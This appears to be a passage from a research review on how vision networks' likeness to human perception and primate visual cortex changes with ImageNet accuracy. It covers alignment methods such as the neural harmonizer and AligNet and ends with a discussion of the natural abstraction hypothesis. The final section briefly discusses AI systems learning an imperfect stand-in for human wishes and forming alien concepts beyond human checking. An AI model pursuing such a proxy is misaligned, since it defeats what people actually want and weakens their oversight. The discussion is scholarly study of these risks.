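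The choice of models may also exaggerate the drop in human feature agreement that Fel and colleagues found in 2022. DenseNet121 had the highest agreement of 84 networks, at 38 percent, whereas they singled out ConvNeXt, at 22 percent, for its accuracy. Even if agreement were unrelated to accuracy, the highest of 84 scores would lie about 2.4 standard deviations above the average. If ConvNeXt's agreement were average, a standard deviation of six or seven points would be enough to produce the whole 16-point gap.

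The problem does not affect Qian and colleagues' figure of −0.70, which includes all 43 networks. It also cannot explain why the perceptual scores in Kumar and colleagues' study fell while a single network was training. Researchers could check the frontier by repeatedly drawing the same number of networks from each band of accuracy and comparing the best scores.

### What dominates a network and what it uses

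The choice of measure matters because a network can contain a feature that matches IT but causes only small changes in the network's activity. Regression can still use such a feature, but decision variable correlation may miss it because Qian and colleagues first compress the activity to its 25 strongest directions.

One might expect such weak features to be unimportant to the network. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Biases*, review experiments that show otherwise. The researchers trained small networks on strings of 32 ones and zeros, with two questions to answer about each string:

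- **An easy question:** is one particular digit a 1?
- **A hard question:** do four other digits add up to an odd number?

The networks learned to answer both questions reliably on new strings, with a separate output for each. But in the layer just before the outputs, the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 percent. A researcher who looked only at the directions with the most variation would have missed the hard feature.

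Lampinen and colleagues describe two main reasons why simple features take up a larger share of a network's activity than complicated ones. The first is that networks tend to learn simple features earlier, and these keep their larger share. The gap narrowed when the researchers trained a network on the hard question first. The second is that a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, which produce different patterns of activity, so the signal spreads over more directions.

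This imbalance can mislead representational similarity analysis. A network trained on both the easy and the hard question looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question, and very different from one trained only on the hard question. Even networks trained only on the hard question did not look particularly similar to each other. These tasks were small and artificial, though Lampinen and colleagues cite similar biases in convolutional networks and transformers.

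The results suggest how one network could score higher on regression and lower on decision variable correlation. An accurate network might keep the features it shares with IT while features that help separate ImageNet's 1,000 categories come to dominate its activity. Regression would still pick up the shared features, but similarity would decline on a measure based on the strongest directions in the network's activity.

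This explanation has two difficulties. Qian and colleagues obtained nearly the same correlation when they kept 50 directions instead of 25, so the shared features would have to be weaker still. Also, similarity measured by representational similarity analysis, which likewise gives more weight to dominant features, correlated negatively with accuracy in Qian and colleagues' networks but rose weakly with scale in Gokce and colleagues'. The measure is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for the disagreement.

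The choice of layer may explain some of the rest, because Qian and colleagues used the last layer, where the features that help predict the labels should be strongest.

Regression has its own bias against weak features. Most studies, including Gokce and colleagues', penalise large weights to keep the fit stable, but a weak feature needs a large weight to affect the prediction. The score also depends most on predicting whatever varies most in the neurons' responses. If simple features dominate those responses too, many different networks will get similar scores because they all share those features.

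A noise ceiling based on how well one animal predicts another has a related problem. Two animals may compute the same complicated feature in different ways, and the mismatch then looks like noise. A network could reach such a ceiling without having the feature. In one experiment that Lampinen and colleagues review, networks trained on hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on several easy tasks, which could not solve the hard ones.

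### Equal scores with different matches behind them

A prediction score averages over a brain area's whole response, so two networks can get the same score by predicting different parts of it. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, developed a method for identifying which parts a network predicts. They used fMRI recordings of eight people who had each seen the same 515 photographs several times.

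1. They split the repeated responses of one brain area into two halves and predicted each half from the other. Patterns of activity that this recovers again and again are reproducible dimensions of the response. The three most reproducible ones carried 88.6 percent of the total weight on average.
2. They predicted the area's responses from a network, or from another person's brain.
3. They measured how much of each reproducible dimension the predictions could express. If θ is the angle between a dimension and the space in which the predictions vary, the coverage is cos²θ. It is 1 if the dimension lies inside that space, 0.75 if it is 30 degrees away and 0 if it is at a right angle.

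Another person's brain covered 96 percent of the leading dimension. It covered 87 percent of the first ten dimensions together, with more reproducible dimensions weighted more heavily.

The team then compared trained networks with untrained networks of the same design. In 29 pairs, the two predicted brain responses about equally well, with correlations no more than 0.01 apart. In 23 of these pairs, coverage differed by more than it usually does between two human brains that predict equally well. The trained network had the higher coverage in 21 of the 23.

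Networks can therefore differ in ways that a flat prediction score doesn't show. Here the difference mostly favoured the trained networks, so the usual score understated the benefit of training. We can't assume that a plateau conceals a decline. The study covered only V1 to V4, not the human counterpart of IT, and compared trained networks with untrained ones rather than very accurate networks with moderately accurate ones.

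Relations between brain areas offer another test, which a single score leaves out. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared a broad range of vision models with human visual cortex, using regression and representational similarity analysis. Very different models got practically equivalent scores, so ranking them did little to show which was the better model of the brain.

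One proposal is to compare patterns of alignment. A region in one person's brain resembles some regions in another person's brain more than others, and these similarities form a profile. A model layer's similarities to the same regions form a second profile, and the correlation between the two shows whether the layer relates to the rest of the visual system as the brain region does. A layer could match IT fairly well but fail this test because it matches V1 just as well.

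### Different pictures, different rankings

The choice of pictures can also change which networks look most brain-like. *Ventral Stream Responses to Inanimate Objects are Equally Aligned with AlexNet (2012)* (Torres Diaz and Alvarez, 2025) compared AlexNet with networks at the top of the Brain-Score rankings and with DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer, using fMRI recordings of ten people looking at 72 inanimate objects on white backgrounds.

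The researchers left out animals on purpose. The difference between living and non-living things is the largest source of variation in these brain responses, so a network can score well just by separating the two. With only objects left, it has to get the finer distinctions right to score well.

Torres Diaz and Alvarez found that no network beat AlexNet in any of the three parts of visual cortex they tested, and AlexNet was significantly better in most cases. The choice of layer does not explain this, since they picked each network's best layer using half of the participants and scored it on the other half. All the networks left much of the reliable variation unexplained in the front part of the object-selective cortex.

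The result suggests that a decade of engineering brought no progress on these objects, but it is hard to generalise from 72 pictures. The result also depends on a measure that does not allow reweighting, whereas Brain-Score's rankings rely on regression. Torres Diaz and Alvarez point out that AlexNet had no such advantage in an earlier large comparison on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which includes animals. Either the pictures or the measure could explain the difference.

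Brain-Score may also be a poor guide to kinds of vision that its tests do not cover. de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, examined textures such as striped, woven and blotchy surfaces. They took 5,640 photographs that people had sorted into 47 classes. For each photograph, they recorded which features of a network tended to occur together, regardless of where in the picture they were. A program then used these records to group the photographs into 47 clusters, and the team measured how much the clusters revealed about the human classes.

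A perfect match would have given about 5.5 bits of information, and the best networks reached about 2.7. Across 12 convolutional networks, the number of bits did not correlate significantly with any Brain-Score measure. The correlation with the score for inferior temporal cortex (IT) was −0.10.

However, with only 12 networks, a measured correlation of −0.10 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.64 to 0.50. The study therefore shows that a high Brain-Score does not guarantee humanlike grouping of textures, but it can't show that the two are unrelated.

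In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution*, Ren and Bashivan (2024) tested whether predictions stay accurate on unusual pictures. They used V4 recordings from three macaques that had seen rendered objects and computer-generated abstract patterns. For each of 38 networks, they fitted the regression on some of the objects, then used it to predict responses to other objects and to the patterns.

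The predictions correlated above 0.6 with the responses of 85 percent of the recording sites for objects, but only 38 percent for patterns. A ResNet50 fitted to the patterns instead predicted responses to other patterns much better, but barely predicted responses to objects. The network contained enough information to predict responses to each kind of picture, but no single weighting of its units worked for both. A model that computed what V4 neurons compute should not need a new weighting for each set of pictures.

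Ordinary pictures were also poor at distinguishing the layers of a network. For many sites, the first layer of ResNet50 predicted responses to objects almost as well as the best layer. Later layers often predicted responses to the patterns considerably better than the first layer did. If object pictures barely distinguish a network's first layer from its later ones, small differences between whole networks on such pictures are weak evidence of a trend.

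Ren and Bashivan also tested whether networks that recognise objects better under unusual conditions better predict how neurons respond to unusual pictures. None of the common benchmarks for such recognition predicted how well a network would do this. Adversarially trained networks often predicted responses to the patterns substantially better, but the most robust of them were not reliably the best.

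This contrasts with Qian and colleagues' finding that adversarial training brought networks no closer to the monkeys. The studies do not contradict each other, because they used different measures, pictures and brain areas. But whether adversarial training appears to help can depend on the test.

### A comparison that could settle the disagreement

The existing studies change too many things at once to show which choice produces the decline. To find out, researchers would have to apply all the measures to the same networks and recordings.

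The networks should cover the range from 50 to 90 percent ImageNet accuracy evenly, with enough of them above 70 percent to measure a slope there. If scores at a given accuracy have a standard deviation of 0.03, and the true fall between 70 and 85 percent is 0.02, a study would need about 210 networks in that range to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall. In practice it would need more, because networks of the same family tend to have similar scores. The TIMM library is large enough for this. The sample should also include some networks that differ only in the number of training pictures and others that differ only in training recipe, since these two sources of accuracy may have opposite effects.

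The newer macaque recordings that Gokce and colleagues used are a better choice than those from the Majaj and Hong experiment. The monkeys in the newer experiment saw far more pictures, all photographs of real objects, and the experimenters recorded from 1,024 electrodes. But there were only two monkeys, so a small difference between networks might not hold in a third.

Each network would need two scores, one at its best layer, chosen using separate pictures, and one at the last layer before its label outputs. The comparison should include regression from network units to neurons, the reverse regression, and decision variable correlation. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* found that, in mouse data, mapping in both directions can separate candidate models more clearly than mapping only from model to brain.

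Different patterns in the results above 70 percent accuracy would point to different explanations:

| What falls as accuracy rises | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Regression scores at the best layer, averaged over all networks | Networks lose information that IT carries |
| Decision variable correlation at the best layer, but not regression | The information remains, but other features dominate |
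| Scores at the last layer only | The end of the network specialises in ImageNet's labels |
| Reverse regression only | Networks add features that the recorded neurons do not carry |
| The line through the best networks only | Uneven sampling |

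## Whether accuracy itself or the way models are trained causes the gap

Showing that more accurate networks are less humanlike wouldn't explain why. High accuracy might require features that people don't use, which would make some loss of similarity to people unavoidable. Or ordinary training might reward only accuracy and do nothing to keep networks humanlike. Comparing existing networks can't settle this, because engineers built nearly all of them for accuracy. Researchers can learn more by training a network to be humanlike as well as accurate and checking whether its accuracy suffers. Several teams have done so, using maps of the image regions people rely on, judgments of which objects are alike, or brain recordings.

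### The neural harmonizer

Fel and colleagues designed the neural harmonizer to penalise a network when its feature importance map differs from people's. It leaves the network's design alone and changes only the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = λ₁ Σ_i ‖z(P_i(g))⁺ − z(P_i(h))⁺‖ + cross-entropy + λ₂ Σ θ²

Here g is the network's gradient map for an image and h is the human map from ClickMe. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two outer terms.

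Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. Without the cross-entropy term, a network could match the human maps yet recognise nothing. The last term is weight decay, and θ stands for the network's weights.

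The first term is the new one. Training computes it as follows.

1. Blur and shrink both maps repeatedly, which gives a version of each at several scales. P_i is the version at scale i.
2. At each scale, subtract the map's average from every value and divide by the standard deviation. This is the function z.
3. Set negative values to zero, so that only regions of above-average importance remain. The raised plus sign stands for this step.
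4. Measure the distance between the two maps (the square root of the summed squared differences) and add up the distances over all scales.

Suppose a picture of a bird on a branch has only four parts. People mark the bird's head, so their map is 0, 0, 0, 4. The network relies on the branch, so its map is 4, 0, 0, 0. Both maps have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.73. Step 2 turns each 4 into 1.73 and each 0 into −0.58, and step 3 turns each −0.58 into 0. The distance between the two maps is then the square root of 1.73² + 1.73², or 2.45.

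If the network's map were 0, 0, 0, 0.04, the distance would be zero, even though its raw values are a hundred times smaller than the human ones. Fel and colleagues wanted the penalty to ignore size because gradients and click counts have no common unit, and a penalty that depended on their size could disrupt training. With the comparison at coarser scales, a network gets credit for relying on roughly the right area even if its map is wrong in the fine detail.

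Step 3 also allows a network to keep using the background if its reliance is spread so thinly that no part of the background rises above the map's average.

### Accuracy and likeness rising together

Fel and colleagues trained VGG16, ResNet50, EfficientNetB0 and a vision transformer in this way. They used all of ImageNet's training pictures and applied the map penalty only to those that had a human map.

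After training with human maps, the vision transformer's human feature agreement rose from 28.7 to 72.6 percent, and its ImageNet accuracy improved by 4 percent. VGG16 and ResNet50 also improved on both measures. EfficientNetB0 gained a lot of agreement but hardly any accuracy. The team also trained ResNet50 and VGG16 with the same settings but no human maps, and both only matched their published accuracy. They did not run this check on the vision transformer, so some of its accuracy gain could come from the training settings.

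A single network that improves on both measures is enough to refute the claim that higher accuracy must reduce agreement with people. But the result covers only popular networks that were easy to train. Fel and colleagues did not harmonize the very largest models, and they note that retraining CLIP would be too expensive and might need more human maps than ClickMe provides.

The agreement score of 72.6 percent also measures nearly the same thing the network was trained to do. The test pictures were new, so the network had not simply memorised the maps, but the maps came from the same game and the team compared them with the same kind of gradient. The results on other tests therefore matter more. Harmonized networks also agreed better with the maps from Clicktionary, where people had played with human partners. In the timed test with partly hidden animals, the harmonized vision transformer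 was highly accurate and had a humanlike pattern of success, although the loss included nothing about how much of an animal a network needs to see.

Fel and colleagues predicted that harmonizing would also improve predictions of neural responses. Linsley and colleagues tested this in 2023 with six harmonized networks, including convolutional networks and designs that use attention. On each of their three electrode arrays in IT, the harmonized networks predicted the neurons significantly better than the best of the 135 ordinary networks, although their training had included no neural data. This is a demanding comparison, because the best of 135 networks probably scored well partly by luck.

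However, all three arrays were in face patches, and the gain could be much smaller in parts of IT that prefer other objects. When a picture showed an animal, ClickMe players tended to mark parts of its face, so training on their maps teaches a network to give weight to faces, which neurons in face patches respond to most. Linsley and colleagues point out that the maps were for recognising ImageNet's objects, which do not include people, but animal faces also have eyes and mouths. For the other parts of IT, the team reported only the public scores of ordinary networks.

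Even in the face patches, the harmonized networks explained only 50 to 60 percent of the variance. Linsley and colleagues call the method a partial and short-term solution. They suggest collecting human maps for all 1.2 million ImageNet training pictures instead of about 200,000. They also expect that networks that learned about the visual world more as primates do would predict the neurons even better.

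### Teaching networks which objects belong together

Feature importance maps concern one picture at a time and contain no information about which objects are alike. ImageNet labels contain little of this information either. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* that a classifier has to keep 1,000 categories apart but may arrange them in any way. Its loss doesn't reward placing tabby cats closer to other cats than to raccoons. Networks that learn by matching pictures with captions have a similar freedom, because once a group of pictures is far enough from the others, its exact position hardly affects the loss.

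The team tried to correct the arrangement with 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people had made about pictures from THINGS. Fitting a linear transformation of a network's activity to such choices was already known to increase agreement with people, but the team found that it also badly damaged the network's representations. In a large CLIP network, only 12.2 percent of ImageNet test pictures kept the same nearest neighbour after the transformation.

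Their solution, called gLocal, looks for a transformation that makes the following sum as small as possible:

(1 − α) × human loss + α × local loss + λ × distance from plain scaling

The human loss falls as the transformed activity makes people's actual choices more probable. The local loss rises if the transformation changes which pictures lie close together. The last term penalises any transformation that does more than scale the whole representation evenly. The constants α and λ set the relative weights of these terms.

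| Large CLIP network | Original | Fitted to people only | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Accuracy after five examples per category | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Detecting pictures of an unfamiliar kind | 90.2 | 92.8 | 95.2 |

The last two rows are averages over several tasks, and guessing would score 50 in the final row. With gLocal, the network kept the same nearest neighbour for 76.3 percent of pictures and improved on all three measures.

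The middle column shows the reverse of the trend among accurate networks. When the team fitted the transformation only for likeness, the network became 20 points worse at learning new categories. Adding a term that protected the existing structure prevented this. If the same holds in the other direction, networks may lose likeness in ordinary training only because nothing protects it. The content of the human judgments also mattered. When the team replaced people's choices with wrong ones, the transformation either changed nothing or made the network considerably worse.

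gLocal did much less for networks trained on ImageNet alone. They improved on two tests with very broad categories but hardly at all on the rest. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that a linear transformation can only rearrange concepts that a network already has, and that these networks lack some of the concepts people use.

#### Changing the whole network

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, went further and changed all of a network's weights. This requires far more human judgments than anyone has collected, so they trained one network to imitate human judgments and used it to generate the rest. They call the resulting data AligNet.

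1. They began with SigLIP, a network trained on images and text, and fitted a transformation of its activity to the THINGS choices. The target was the estimated probability of each possible choice, so this "teacher" also learned where people are unsure. Its odd-one-out accuracy rose from 44.2 to 61.7 percent.
2. They sorted ImageNet's pictures into 500 groups according to the teacher's activity and drew 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one group and one from another.
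3. For every triplet, the teacher supplied the probability that people would see each pair as the closest.
4. Other networks, the "students", adjusted their weights to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

The students included vision transformers trained on ImageNet labels, self-supervised networks, and networks trained on images with text. To test them, the team collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people on three kinds of triplet made from ImageNet pictures. The triplets tested broad distinctions between categories, fine distinctions within one category, and the boundaries between categories. The table gives the range of agreement between the networks and people.

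| Pictures in the triplet | Before | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From three different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| All from one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The networks can score higher than the rate at which people agree with each other because the researchers compared the networks' choices with the majority choice, which is easier to predict than one person's choice.

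Before alignment, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 36.1 percent on triplets of pictures from three different categories, where guessing gives 33.3 percent. When two of the pictures shared a category, such classifiers came close to the level of human agreement or exceeded it. The labels required the models to group pictures of the same category but gave no guidance on how different categories relate. The unaligned transformer placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, whereas the aligned one placed them near other animals.

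The students also became uncertain about the same triplets as people. For triplets of pictures from three different categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

AligNet improved the networks' accuracy at classifying pictures after seeing a single example of each category in 32 of 40 cases. It also improved every network's accuracy on a collection of photographs that networks tend to get wrong, by up to 9.5 percentage points. These tests measure performance on new tasks and unusual pictures, whereas the reported declines in likeness to humans accompany higher accuracy on standard ImageNet. The results therefore do not show directly that AligNet would reverse those declines.

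Most of the human tests also resemble the training. The new choices came from new people and pictures, but the question was the same. Other tests used different tasks, but people were still judging similarity when they rated or arranged the pictures. In addition, a student trained only on ImageNet pictures was learning from a teacher network trained on millions of pictures with text, so part of its improvement on other tasks may come from the teacher's broader training data rather than from people's judgments.

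### Trying the aligned networks on brain signals

A test using brain recordings shows that a model that is humanlike in one way isn't automatically humanlike in another. In *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain*, Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) used EEG recordings to try to identify which picture a person had seen. They trained a program to convert the EEG signal into an image network's representation of the picture. The program then picked the closest match from 200 pictures that weren't used in training, so guessing would be right 0.5 percent of the time.

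Harmonized and gLocal networks did about as well in this role as the ordinary versions, and only sometimes better. Networks adjusted with another method, DreamSim, did far better, with the share of correct matches rising from 20.6 to 41.9 percent for DINOv2 and from 28.6 to 42.5 percent for CLIP. DreamSim also uses human similarity judgments, but of pictures that differ in features such as layout, pose and viewing angle.

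Rajabi and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. People in the EEG experiment saw each picture for a tenth of a second, which is enough for an impression of its shapes and colours. The judgments behind gLocal mostly concern categories, and ClickMe players could inspect a picture closely. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because harmonized networks had become more humanlike in Fel and colleagues' animal test, which also used brief exposures, and DreamSim still helped with MEG recordings of people who saw each picture for half a second.

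Like reverse predictivity, the test runs from the brain to the network, so it can favour simpler representations. The benefit was also less reliable when the program had to interpret the EEG of someone it had not trained on. In that case, DreamSim brought a significant improvement with only two of the six image networks, CLIP and OpenCLIP.

### Training on brain recordings

The most direct way to improve a network's predictions of the brain is to train it on brain data. Gokce and colleagues did this with networks already trained to classify ImageNet. They first fitted the usual readout from network to brain and froze it. They then adjusted the network's weights to improve the predictions, alternating between batches of brain data and labelled ImageNet pictures so that the network would not forget how to classify.

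Predictions improved with more brain data, with no sign of levelling off in the recordings now available. The exception was the noisiest EEG set, where training made the network slightly worse. The improvement also carried over between kinds of recording. Training on fMRI, for instance, usually improved predictions of EEG and MEG from other people, so the networks had not just learned patterns specific to one scanner or a few brains. Training on later visual areas helped more than training on early ones. Gokce and colleagues suggest this may be because a network's later layers can undo a change made in an early layer, and because later areas carry more abstract information that is useful across experiments.

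But the gains are very small. A small vision transformer's average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3 to 76.9 percent. The largest gain was from 0.539 to 0.547, in a large vision transformer. Replacing the linear readout with the team's attention readout raised the average by 0.011 without changing the network. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt gained little from training on brain data and got worse on some recordings.

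All five networks in the comparison lost some accuracy. Likeness to the brain and accuracy may compete. The loss could also have occurred because the networks' weights already suited ImageNet, so almost any additional demand would move them away from those weights. The harmonizer experiments make the second explanation more likely because accuracy rose in them, although they used a different measure of likeness.

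#### Small models of single neurons

Neuroscientists can also train a network only to predict neurons' responses, without training it to recognize objects. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) did this for macaque V4 in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*. They alternated between recording responses and training the model, so that each round of recording could build on what the model had learned. According to Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain*, the resulting model predicted responses more than 30 percent better than competing models.

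This model had 60 million parameters. Cowley and colleagues then found models that made nearly the same predictions with only about 12,000 parameters, 5,000 times fewer, which was small enough for the researchers to trace how they worked. The compact models had similar filters in their early stages, but each combined the results differently. One responded to dots, and the team used its workings to form a hypothesis about how real dot-detecting neurons in V4 might be wired. Models of V1 and IT neurons could also shrink a great deal.

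The compact models show that a model can predict a neuron in V4 without being large or good at naming objects. The 30 percent lead also suggests that existing models had been well short of what is possible there, and that noise in the recordings does not explain all of the shortfall. But the compact models were never meant to recognise objects, so they do not show that one network can have both high accuracy and a close match to the brain.

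### Design, images, objective or useful shortcuts

A network's design now looks like the weakest explanation for the gap. Linsley and colleagues considered whether newer networks predict IT badly because they have many more layers than the visual cortex. But harmonizing improved the predictions without changing the design, and AligNet brought differently trained vision transformers to similar levels of agreement with people. Design still affects how easily a network changes. Vision transformers gained most from the harmonizer and generally gained more than convolutional networks from brain data, perhaps because convolution builds in more assumptions about images and leaves less to learn.

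The choice of training images matters, as the DINOv3 experiments with human-centred pictures showed, but it does not seem to be the main obstacle either, because the harmonizer and AligNet both produced large gains with ImageNet's own pictures. Changing only the pictures has had mixed results. In the 2025 study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, networks trained on EcoSet, whose categories reflect what matters to people, matched human similarity judgments very poorly. Linsley and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on videos from cameras worn on infants' heads predicted neural responses about as well as ImageNet networks did, but needed far less data. More natural images may therefore make learning more efficient without making the trained networks more brainlike.

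The evidence is strongest for the training objective as a cause of the gap. Networks matched people on the distinctions that their training rewarded and often failed on those it ignored, and adding a reward for matching human maps or judgments closed much of the gap. It is less clear whether the problem is the objective itself or the information available to it. Muttenthaler and colleagues raised this question in 2023 about networks trained on images with text. Captions may contain too little information about how distant concepts relate, or they may contain enough but the objective, which mostly compares close matches, fails to extract it. AligNet's results can't separate these explanations because AligNet adds both a new objective and new information from people. Training on the same captions with an objective that rewards a good overall arrangement of concepts could show which is right.

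Either way, the missing information in each of these experiments came from people or brains. The harmonizer needed about 200,000 human maps, and AligNet needed millions of human choices. The results show that a network can become more humanlike without losing accuracy, but they give no reason to expect this from a network trained only for accuracy. Broader training alone had not closed the gap in 2025 either. On the new odd-one-out choices, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two now-outdated Google models that process both images and text, did about as well as the better vision networks or slightly better, but clearly worse than the networks trained with AligNet.

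The remaining possibility is that some features help machines but not people, such as watermarks or the overall statistics of a background. If so, a network trained not to rely on them should lose accuracy. The harmonized networks did not, which suggests that at their level of accuracy, the features people use helped more than the ones the penalty discouraged. This may change near the top of the ImageNet ranking, where networks already match or exceed human accuracy. Some of the labels are also wrong, so further gains may depend on features that people ignore.

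The harmonizer could also test this. Researchers would train some of the most accurate networks twice, once with the right human maps and once with maps shuffled between pictures, so that any loss of accuracy from the added penalty itself would affect both versions. If the version with the right maps were less accurate than the other, the accuracy of these networks would depend partly on features that people don't use.

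## What the evidence implies for shared concepts in more capable systems

The harmonizer and AligNet made networks more humanlike by adding information from people. Some researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people want, hope that capable systems will need little help of this kind. They expect very different learners to arrive at the concepts people use, because those concepts describe the world efficiently. This is called the natural abstraction hypothesis. Vision models are one of the few ways to test it, because researchers can compare them with people picture by picture.

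### The natural abstraction argument

The hypothesis comes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. An abstraction, in his sense, is a summary of a thing that leaves out most of its detail. He explained how such summaries could help with alignment in *Alignment By Default* (2020), and Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) took the hypothesis apart in *Natural Abstractions*. Put together, the argument has five steps:

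1. Most details of a thing have no predictable effect on anything far away, because noise drowns them out. A mouse running from a cat gains nothing by tracking each of the cat's hairs, but it has to track where the cat is heading.
2. A learner with limited capacity therefore predicts best if it keeps the summary and drops the rest.
3. The same details wash out for every learner, so different learners arrive at similar summaries. People's everyday concepts, such as "tree", are among them.
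4. A network that predicts well will thus contain human concepts in a simple form, such as a single direction in its activity.
5. When developers later train the network on examples of what people want, training can use the concepts that are already there.

Wentworth was mainly interested in human values. He gave about a 70 percent chance that networks trained to predict would contain them in a simple form (step 4) and, if they did, a 10 to 20 percent chance that further training would use that form (step 5). Multiplying the two gives 7 to 14 percent. His own overall estimate was about 10 percent, so even the main advocate of the hypothesis did not think shared concepts would be enough.

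The vision evidence bears on step 3, and partly on step 4, because it shows whether networks that learn from pictures end up with the same summaries as people. Objects should be an easier case than values, since the concept "tree" depends mostly on trees, while "justice" also depends on human instincts and history. If networks failed to share people's concepts of objects, that would be a bad sign for values, but success with objects would not guarantee success with values.

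Chan and colleagues split the claim in step 3 into two parts, that most systems keep some subset of the same information and that this information comes in roughly separate pieces. Suppose one system tracks a gear's speed and its temperature, and another tracks only a weighted sum of the two. Both discard almost everything about the gear, but they share no concept. If many such mixtures work equally well, capable systems could all abstract efficiently and still not share concepts. Something similar happens in vision networks, where a fitted reweighting of the units often reveals distinctions that are hard to see in the raw activity.

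Evidence against the hypothesis is harder to define. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an online critique, describes two systems with the same goals, one with a colour camera and one with a black-and-white camera. If only the first developed a concept of blue, few people would conclude that blue is not a natural abstraction, because the second system never had the information. Networks and people looking at the same photograph have more similar input. But people have also walked around objects and picked them up, so a defender of the hypothesis can nearly always attribute a mismatch in concepts to some difference in input. A fair test therefore has to state in advance which differences in input matter.

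### Three meanings of a shared concept

Researchers who find that a network "has" a human concept may mean any of three things, and the vision results differ between them.

| Meaning | Typical test | Result among more accurate networks |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can read the concept out of the network's activity | Regression to neurons, transformations fitted to human choices | Plateau in some collections, fall in others |
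| The concept organises which pictures the network treats as similar | Odd-one-out choices without fitting, representational similarity analysis | Almost no relation for odd-one-out choices, conflicting trends for brain data |
| The concept drives the network's decisions | Feature importance maps, recognition from fragments, patterns of errors | Fall for maps and fragments, improvement for errors on some altered pictures |

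Decision variable correlation belongs mostly in the first row, despite its name. Qian and colleagues fitted a new axis to separate two categories, so an outside observer could use the resulting decision variable, but the network itself may not. The same applies to Gokce and Schrimpf's behavioural score, which comes from a classifier they trained on each network's activity.

A concept can be present in the first sense and absent in the other two, as in a hypothetical network with two units. One unit responds to the shape of a cow. The other responds to grass, and its response is stronger. The network labels a picture "cow" if the two responses add up to at least 2.

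| Picture | Cow-shape unit | Grass unit | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 1 | 2 | 3 | Cow |
| Cow on a beach | 1 | 0 | 1 | Not a cow |
| Horse on grass | 0 | 2 | 2 | Cow |

A researcher who reads only the first unit can tell every cow from every horse, so the network represents the concept. But the cosine similarity is 0.89 between the cow on grass and the horse on grass, and only 0.45 between the two cows, so the network groups the pictures by background. Its decisions also depend on the grass. If almost every grassy picture in training showed a cow, this rule would rarely be wrong, so training would do little to change it.

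Fel and colleagues' vision transformer may have been a real example of this, because training it on maps of the image regions people find important for recognizing objects changed what its decisions depended on but hardly changed its attention.

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren add a philosophical reason to care about the third meaning. They draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that what an internal state represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it to succeed at its tasks. On that account, if the cow-shape unit had no effect on the imaginary network's decisions, it would hardly represent cows, however well a regression could use it.

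Wentworth's argument needs both kinds of sharing. Step 4 requires that a concept be easy to read out. He points out that a simulation of every molecule in a forest contains everything about its trees, yet someone would still have to work out which molecules belong to a tree. Step 5 requires that the system's decisions depend on the concept, and here he sees the same danger as with the grass. Any data about what people want are an imperfect stand-in for what they actually want, and a system may score better by learning the stand-in. A stable neural predictivity score therefore gives some support to step 4 but almost none to step 5.

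### The pessimistic reading

Alignment researchers discussed the possibility of a rise and a fall before vision scientists reported one. In 2019 Evan Hubinger summarised the ideas of Chris Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Olah had noticed that stronger vision networks tended to have clearer concepts. For example, InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older and less accurate AlexNet. He thought weak networks lacked the capacity for the concepts they needed and used confused ones instead. He expected the trend to continue up to about human-level performance, after which networks would learn concepts that were still crisp but "quite alien". Hubinger presents this as his own understanding of Olah's view, and the accompanying curve was a conjecture, not a plot of data.

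The declines reported by Linsley, Fel and their colleagues are consistent with this view. While a network is worse than people at recognising objects, it can improve by learning the features people use. Once it has learned most of them, further gains have to come from features people ignore, such as watermarks. If the same held for AI systems in general, their concepts would become less like ours just as the systems became too capable for people to check their work directly.

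The timing fits Olah's conjecture less well, because perceptual scores began to fall in networks that still had plenty of human features left to learn. At least that decline needs another explanation. The conjecture was also about whether people can understand a network's concepts, and a network could become less like monkey IT without becoming harder to understand.

A broader reply is that ImageNet accuracy measures a narrow skill. Huh and colleagues' argument from many tasks applies here. A watermark may help a network label photographs, but it does little for a system that must also answer questions about a scene and guide a robot's hand. Networks trained on very large and varied datasets make more humanlike errors, which gives this reply some support.

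Chan and colleagues mention that researchers found human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any person. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human games to copy, so human data cannot explain the match. This counts against the idea that systems above human level replace human concepts entirely. It is evidence only for the first meaning, though, because being able to read a human concept out of AlphaZero does not show how much that concept contributes to its best moves.

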